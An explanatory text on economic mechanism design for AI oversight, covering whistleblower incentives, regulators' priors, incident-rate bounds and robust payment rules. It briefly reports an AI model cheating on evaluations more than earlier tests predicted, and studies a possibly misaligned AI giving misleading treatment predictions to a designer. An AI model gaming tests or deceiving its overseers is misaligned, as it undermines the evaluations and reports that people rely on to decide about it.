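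An employee may have seen a danger but have no document to prove it. If the authorities investigate every such report and nothing else, each investigation reveals that somebody has spoken. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model a wrongdoer who threatens to punish the likely informant if the authorities intervene. They show that the authorities must make their response partly random, so that an intervention is weaker evidence of a report.

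Suppose a developer will dismiss the one employee who knows about a danger whenever the authority investigates. Dismissal costs the employee *L*. If an investigation follows the employee's own report, the employee also receives an award worth *A* on average. The authority investigates with probability *x* after a report and *y* without one. Reporting is then worth *x*(*A* − *L*) to the employee, and silence is worth −*yL*. When *A* is less than *L*, the employee gains by reporting only if

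*x*/*y* < *L*/(*L* − *A*).

If *L* is $2 million and *A* is $1.5 million, the authority can investigate after a report at most four times as often as it does without one. The table gives the employee's expected payoffs in millions of dollars.

| Chance of investigation after a report | Chance without a report | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from silence | Employee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
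| 100% | 0% | −0.50 | 0 | Silence |
| 100% | 10% | −0.50 | −0.20 | Silence |
| 30% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.20 | Report |
| 60% | 20% | −0.30 | −0.40 | Report |
| 100% | 30% | −0.50 | −0.60 | Report |

The authority can receive more reports by acting on fewer of them. It can also do more random audits, which protect informants by making it harder to tell whether a report prompted an audit. In this example, it can investigate every report if it already audits 30% of developers at random.

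Random investigations also make the threat harder for the developer to maintain. When the authority investigates only after reports, the developer never has to carry out a threat that silences the employee. With random investigations, the developer sometimes has to dismiss an employee who stayed silent to keep its threat credible.

The authority can learn something about wrongdoing from these reports without a prior. It can't infer much from the number of reports alone, because an industry with no reports may be either well behaved or intimidated. But suppose the authority raises its two probabilities from 30% and 10% to 60% and 20%. The ratio is still 3, so employees at companies that continue to hide dangers have the same reason to speak or stay silent as before. If reports from the same group of companies then fall from 40 to 25, at least 15 companies must have changed their conduct. More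 may have changed, because some may have had employees who weren't reporting in the first place.

This bound holds even if the authority doesn't know how many companies were hiding dangers, or how many employees make false reports out of malice. It assumes that the employees' incentives have not otherwise changed and that the fall is too large to be chance. It would therefore work better for hundreds of companies that use AI models than for the handful that train the most capable ones. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first making responses random enough to get people to report, then increasing enforcement while keeping the ratio fixed.

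An experiment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer supports the idea that people are more willing to report problems when randomness hides who complained. Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by phone about harassment and automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so nobody could tell whether a particular worker had complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, both from rates below 2%.

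Because the researchers know how often the system adds a complaint, they can subtract the added ones. If it turns 20% of answers into complaints at random and 24% of all answers end up as complaints, the true rate is (24% − 20%)/80%, or 5%. A regulator could survey AI company staff this way, but the results would be less accurate for small teams. With 50 answers, the standard error would be about 7.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 5% estimate.

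### What the law protects

Legal protection reduces an informant's losses, and an award compensates for what remains. In the example, protection that recovered a fifth of the $2 million loss would raise the limit on *x*/*y* from 4 to 16, so the authority could act on far more reports without silencing the employee. But if *A* were zero, partial protection would not lead the employee to report under any policy that responded to reports. Protection without payment therefore relies on employees who value speaking up for its own sake.

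Many AI risks also fall outside older whistleblower laws. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter pointing out that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protections for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, who may otherwise be sued for testing a model without permission.

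SB 53's protections, in force since January 2026, address part of this gap for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. Reports of violations of SB 53 have the same protection.

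Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who reported. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. The law offers no award, and its special protection leaves out contractors and most staff in other roles. Because so few people at a company may qualify, the developer might easily guess who reported.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. The bill would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry. It would protect reports of security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law and failures to respond to substantial dangers, including those to national security. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to waive these rights.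 Like SB 53, the bill offers no reward for reporting.

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. People can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. The EU's general directive on whistleblowers, which covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, was due to apply to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. It doesn't require governments to pay informants. An employee in California can report to the AI Office, but may find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

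AI company employees can still claim an award from the SEC if their report leads to a large enough penalty against the company for misleading investors, for example about the safety of a model. They would have no such claim if the company had described the danger accurately to its investors.

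## What knowing the distribution is worth

A regulator gains from a prior only if the prior leads it to a better rule than it would otherwise have chosen. In the payment example, an evaluation is worth 10 to the regulator. Suppose it costs 3 for a share *p* of developers and 8 for the rest. Paying 3 yields 7*p* on average, and paying 8 yields 2. The low payment is better whenever *p* is above 2/7, about 29%.

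The regulator therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of *p*. If it believes that *p* is 80%, it pays 3 and expects to earn 5.6. If *p* is actually 50%, it earns only 3.5, but paying 3 was still the right choice. If *p* is actually 10%, it earns 0.7 and would have done better by paying 8. Compared with paying 8, acting on the belief gains 3.6 if *p* is 80% and loses 1.3 if *p* is 10%.

The threshold rises with the value of the evaluation. If an evaluation is worth 100, paying 3 yields 97*p* and paying 8 yields 92, so the lower payment is better only when *p* is above about 95%. A regulator that expects evaluations to prevent very large harms should pay enough for every developer to accept, under almost any prior.

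A prior is more dangerous when a regulator uses it to loosen a test. In the licence example, requiring 528 clean trials keeps unsafe developers out, but requiring 299 does not. Suppose ten developers have models that fail once in 10,000 trials, and the regulator gains 1 from approving a safe model and loses 1 from approving an unsafe one. If there is also one unsafe developer, the short test yields 9.66 on average and the long test 9.49. If there are 100 unsafe developers, the short test yields 4.75 and the long test still 9.49. A regulator that chooses the short test because it believes unsafe developers are rare therefore gains 0.17 if there is only one, and loses 4.73 if there are 100.

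### How much data a useful prior needs

A small sample may be enough to show that *p*, the share of developers with a cost of 3, is above 2/7. If *p* were 2/7 or less, the chance of finding four or more such developers in a random sample of five would be less than 3%.

Estimating the rate of rare incidents takes far more data. If each use of a model independently has probability *r* of causing an incident, the chance of *n* uses without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 uses without an incident, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. With one incident, the first figure rises to about 47,000.

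A popular model may reach 30,000 uses very quickly, but the uses have to be independent and resemble those the regulator cares about. If 100 customers each make 300 similar requests, and the model treats all of a customer's requests alike, the record provides only as much evidence as 100 independent uses. The upper bound is then about 3% instead of 0.01%. A long record for one model also provides little evidence about how many models are dangerous.

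### Old models and missing reports

Regulators could build a prior sooner if data on one generation of models applied to the next. Suppose the record of an old model supports an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its incident rate, and the regulator assumes that the new model's rate is at most five times as high. The upper bound for the new model is then 1 in 2,000. But the old record contains no evidence for the factor of five. The regulator could estimate it from changes between earlier generations, but it would have only a few such changes to study.

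Old data are least useful when the old model was harmless because it lacked an ability. A model that can't break into a network will have no break-ins on its record, whether or not it would break in if it could. Tendencies can also change between models. A regulator that relied on METR's tests of earlier models would have expected too little cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol. Data on the cost of evaluations probably carry over better to new models, because that cost depends partly on a company's staff and computer systems.

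Unreported incidents make the record look better than it should. If developers report a share *s* of incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*ns*). When they report one in five, 30,000 uses without a reported incident rule out only rates above 1 in 2,000, and it takes 150,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. The regulator needs a lower limit on *s*, because if developers might report nothing, a clean record is compatible with any incident rate.

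The share *s* also depends on the payment rules. A larger discount for self-reporting may bring in more reports while the number of incidents stays the same, and a regulator could mistake the increase in reports for growing danger. Similarly, a regulator that pays 3 for evaluations collects results only from developers with low costs, and those results may not represent other developers.

Developers may also publish only their best test results. A model that fails 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer runs this test 20 times, the chance of getting at least one clean run to publish is 63%. Requiring developers to register every test before running it would reveal the other runs.

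### Knowing only an average

A payer that can't estimate a whole distribution may still be able to estimate its average reliably. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, consider a seller with one object and a buyer whose value for it lies between 0 and 1. The buyer leaves its bid as a deposit. The seller later learns the buyer's true value at no cost and can return money if the bid was honest, but can't impose a fine. The seller knows the range of values and a lower limit μ on their average.

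When the average buyer's value, μ, is at least 0.315, the seller's best guarantee is μ/(2 − μ), which is 1/3 if μ is 0.5. In that case, one rule leaves the seller with 8v/9 − 1/9 from a buyer whose value is v. Because this formula is linear, the average payment depends only on the average value, and 8/9 × 0.5 − 1/9 = 1/3. No rule can guarantee more, because a quarter of buyers might have a value of 1 and the rest a value of 1/3, and the seller can't earn more than 1/3 on average from them. If the seller knew only the range of values, it couldn't guarantee any revenue.

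Bayrak and Bichler also calculated what each rule would earn if all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely.

| Rule | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Designed for this exact distribution | 0.381 |
| Best guarantee, with the largest feasible payments | 0.372 |
| Best guarantee, with straight-line payments | 0.333 |
| Best fixed price, without inspection | 0.250 |

A rule tailored to the exact distribution earns only about 2.5% more than the better of the two guaranteed rules. In a numerical test, Bayrak and Bichler mixed this distribution with a worst-case distribution with the same average. The tailored rule earned less than the better guaranteed rule once the worst-case distribution made up more than 32.4% of the mixture. Above 71.6%, it also earned less than the straight-line rule.

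For AI, the object could be a licence, and its value could be the developer's revenue, which auditors would measure later. But the model assumes that the seller learns the value even when the buyer doesn't receive the object, and a developer refused a licence would have no revenue to audit.

### Following a prior but keeping the guarantee

The earlier example of a regulator and its supervisor combined a prior with a guaranteed minimum for a single payment. *Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2025) does the same for a buyer deciding how much to buy from a supplier with unknown costs, considering only rules with the best possible guarantee. When only the distribution of costs is in doubt, the buyer should use its prior to choose the quantity, but never buy less than the efficient amount for a supplier with the highest possible cost.

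Suppose that *q* hundred hours of testing are worth 2√*q* to a regulator, and that each hundred hours costs the developer between 1 and 2. The regulator believes all costs in this range are equally likely. It offers a menu of testing amounts, each with a payment, and each developer chooses the option that suits its cost. If the regulator trusts this belief, it buys very little testing from high-cost developers, because low-cost developers then gain less by overstating their costs.

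| Rule | Hours bought at cost 1 | At cost 1.5 | At cost 2 | Average payoff under the prior | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the prior | 100 | 25 | 11 | 0.549 | 0.444 |
| Prior with a minimum purchase | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.534 | 0.500 |
| Same amount from everyone | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Efficient amount at every cost | 100 | 44 | 25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The minimum purchase lowers the average payoff by 0.015 if the prior is right and raises the lowest payoff by 0.056. In this example, knowing the range of costs is worth much more than knowing how they are distributed within it. Paying developers half the value of their testing, a rule that uses neither, would leave the regulator with 0.347 on average and 0.25 at worst. The range helps less when it is wide. If costs were equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, buying the same amount from everyone would yield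 0.1, less than the half-value rule's average of 0.128.

The regulator also has to know the least that testing could be worth. Mishra and colleagues find that when this minimum is uncertain, the regulator may have to buy less testing from developers with intermediate costs, in case it is overestimating the value of their testing.

If the supplier sells to a market, as an evaluator with many clients would, the regulator can cap the supplier's price instead of fixing the quantity. Both methods give the same guarantee. But under the regulator's prior, fixing the quantity works better when the supplier's markups would be large, and capping the price works better when demand is very uncertain.

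### Balancing the best and worst cases

Some payers care about a rule's best case as well as its worst case. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who uses an AI system's predictions to decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth -1, and treating no one is worth 0. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, but doesn't know whether the AI is aligned with the designer's goals. The designer chooses which facts about patients the AI receives and rejects any prediction that contradicts the past data.

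Suppose 25% of patients need treatment. If the designer gives the AI no information, nobody gets treated and the payoff is certain to be 0. If the designer provides a fact that separates a quarter of patients from the rest, the AI might identify everyone who needs treatment, which pays 0.25, or recommend treating a group in which nobody needs it, which pays −0.25. A fact that singles out 1% of patients limits both the gain and the loss to 0.01. With these payoffs, the designer should rely on the AI fully if it gives more weight to the best case, and not at all if it gives more weight to the worst. As with the flat payment, the designer needs only a rough belief.

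A misaligned AI can do more damage when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to 50%. Suppose 40% need treatment and a fact splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. With this split, the designer's payoff is 0.4 at best and −0.6 at worst. Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer may prefer an intermediate option in this case. For example, a fact that singles out just under 20% of patients keeps the payoff between about −0.2 and 0.2.

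A regulator could limit how many approvals depend on an evaluator whose motives it can't check. This would help with uncertainty about the evaluator, but to set the limit, the regulator would need reliable data on what share of models deserve approval, which is the distribution it lacks.

### Learning the distribution while paying

A payer that deals with the same parties repeatedly can learn the distribution over time. But badly set payments can lead people to misreport, which corrupts the data the payer is learning from. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a payer that asks several people to label the same items and rarely learns the right answers.

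The payer starts without knowing how one person's labels relate to another's. It repeatedly estimates this relationship, forms a set of distributions around the estimate (an ambiguity set), and chooses payments that make honest work the labelers' best option under every distribution in the set. As data accumulate, the set shrinks and the payer can offer less. The labelers report honestly with high probability throughout.

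The payer spends more than it would if it knew the distribution from the start. With *N* people and *T* rounds, this extra cost grows roughly in proportion to *N*√*T*, and Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive rule can make it grow more slowly in the worst case. If the extra cost were $100,000 over 100 rounds, it would be about $200,000 over 400 rounds with the same number of people, so the average per round would fall from $1,000 to $500.

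This approach could supply the prior that the original peer-prediction method needs. But Han and colleagues assume that people care only about the current round's payment, and companies that expect to deal with a regulator for years probably won't behave that way. Suppose a regulator buys ten evaluations, one at a time, from a developer whose cost is 3 per evaluation. The regulator offers 3 at first, and if the developer refuses, it offers 8 from then on. If the developer accepts 3 every time, it makes no profit. If it refuses the first offer, it makes a profit of 5 on each of the next nine evaluations, or 45 in total, and the regulator wrongly concludes that the developer's cost is 8.

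The method also assumes that the distribution stays the same from round to round. A new generation of models could change how often evaluators see harm and how often they agree, so the payer would have to widen its ambiguity set and raise its payments again.

### Objections to planning for the worst case

A rule with the best guarantee may protect the payer against something that never happens. Brooks and Songzi Du, who develop worst-case methods, compare a rule that always yields 1 with a rule that yields 2 in every situation except one, where it yields 0. A designer who maximises the guarantee chooses the first rule, even if the exception is far-fetched.

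Brooks and Du reply that a designer should look at the worst case before adopting the rule and exclude that case if it is implausible. In the payment example, the regulator pays 8 only because a developer's cost might be 8. If the regulator can rule out costs above 6, it can pay 6 and be sure of 4 instead of 2. Brooks and Du use a high guarantee to find promising rules and don't treat it as proof that a rule is good.

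Worst-case analysis can also become trivial when a government can force people to take part. In the theory that Brooks and Du survey, the worst case is then that the participants know nothing, so the government can do no better than impose whatever policy seems best in advance. But AI developers clearly know something about their models. Brooks and Du suggest assuming a minimum level of knowledge, though the theory for this is at an early stage.

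Another difficulty is that many rules can have the same guarantee. Three of the four rules for buying testing guarantee 0.5, and Pavan shows that such problems have a continuum of tied rules. Mishra and colleagues break the tie with the designer's prior, which selects the rule with a minimum purchase. Pavan also describes Kambhampati's method, which uses a ranked list of beliefs. It starts with those least favourable to the designer and uses later ones only to break ties. Its strictest version selects the efficient amount of testing at every cost level. In the example, this leaves the regulator with 0.5 and gives developers an average profit of 0.193, so a regulator that cares only about its own payoff would prefer to break the tie with its prior.

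The ambiguity set may be slightly wrong. Suppose a regulator believes that costs lie between 2 and 8 and that the median is 4. At least half of developers would then accept a payment of 4, which guarantees the regulator a payoff of 3. No rule guarantees more, because half of developers might have a cost of 4 and the other half a cost of 8. But if the median is actually 4.01, every developer might refuse, and the guaranteed payoff is zero. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) gives the equivalent example for a seller who knows buyers' median value for a good.

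They find the same weakness in several well-known worst-case rules. It often arises because the rule is tailored to a least favourable distribution made up of a few exact values. Rules that rely on a prior can have the same problem. A regulator that pays exactly 3 because it believes 80% of developers have that cost earns nothing if their cost is actually 3.01. Paying 3.1 would protect it against this error and reduce its expected payoff only from 5.6 to 5.52.

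Small errors in developers' costs have little effect on the regret-minimising random payment derived earlier, because it spreads its payments smoothly. By Ball and Kattwinkel's result for the equivalent selling problem, an average error of 0.1 raises its largest regret only from 2.94 to 3.04. But the random payment that guarantees 42% of the informed payoff pays 8 with a probability of 0.42 and never pays more than 8, so a developer with a cost of 8.1 always refuses and the guarantee drops to zero.

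Ball and Kattwinkel propose adding every distribution within a chosen distance of the original set and solving the problem again. If the regulator in the median example allows for an average error of 0.01 in costs, its best fixed payment is about 4.35, and the guarantee falls from 3 to 2.66. The reduction is large because a tiny average error could mean a much bigger error for the few developers whose costs are close to the payment. The regulator still has to decide how large an error to allow for.

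Guarantees based on an average usually don't need to be adjusted for small errors in that average. If the regulator's figure for the average cost is slightly wrong, moving a small share of developers to a different cost in the assumed distribution corrects it, so the guarantee changes little. Correcting a slightly wrong median could require moving half of them. Ball and Kattwinkel also show that Carroll's guarantee for paying a fixed share of results survives small errors about what the developer can do.

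These findings weaken the claim that worst-case rules are attractive because they are simple. Ball and Kattwinkel argue that this simplicity often comes from tailoring a rule to a few exact cases. Brooks and Du admit that they can't define simplicity, and that participants may not work out their best strategy in a complicated mechanism. They suggest that their rules may still work, because the guarantees only require participants to notice when a small change in their behaviour would leave them better off.
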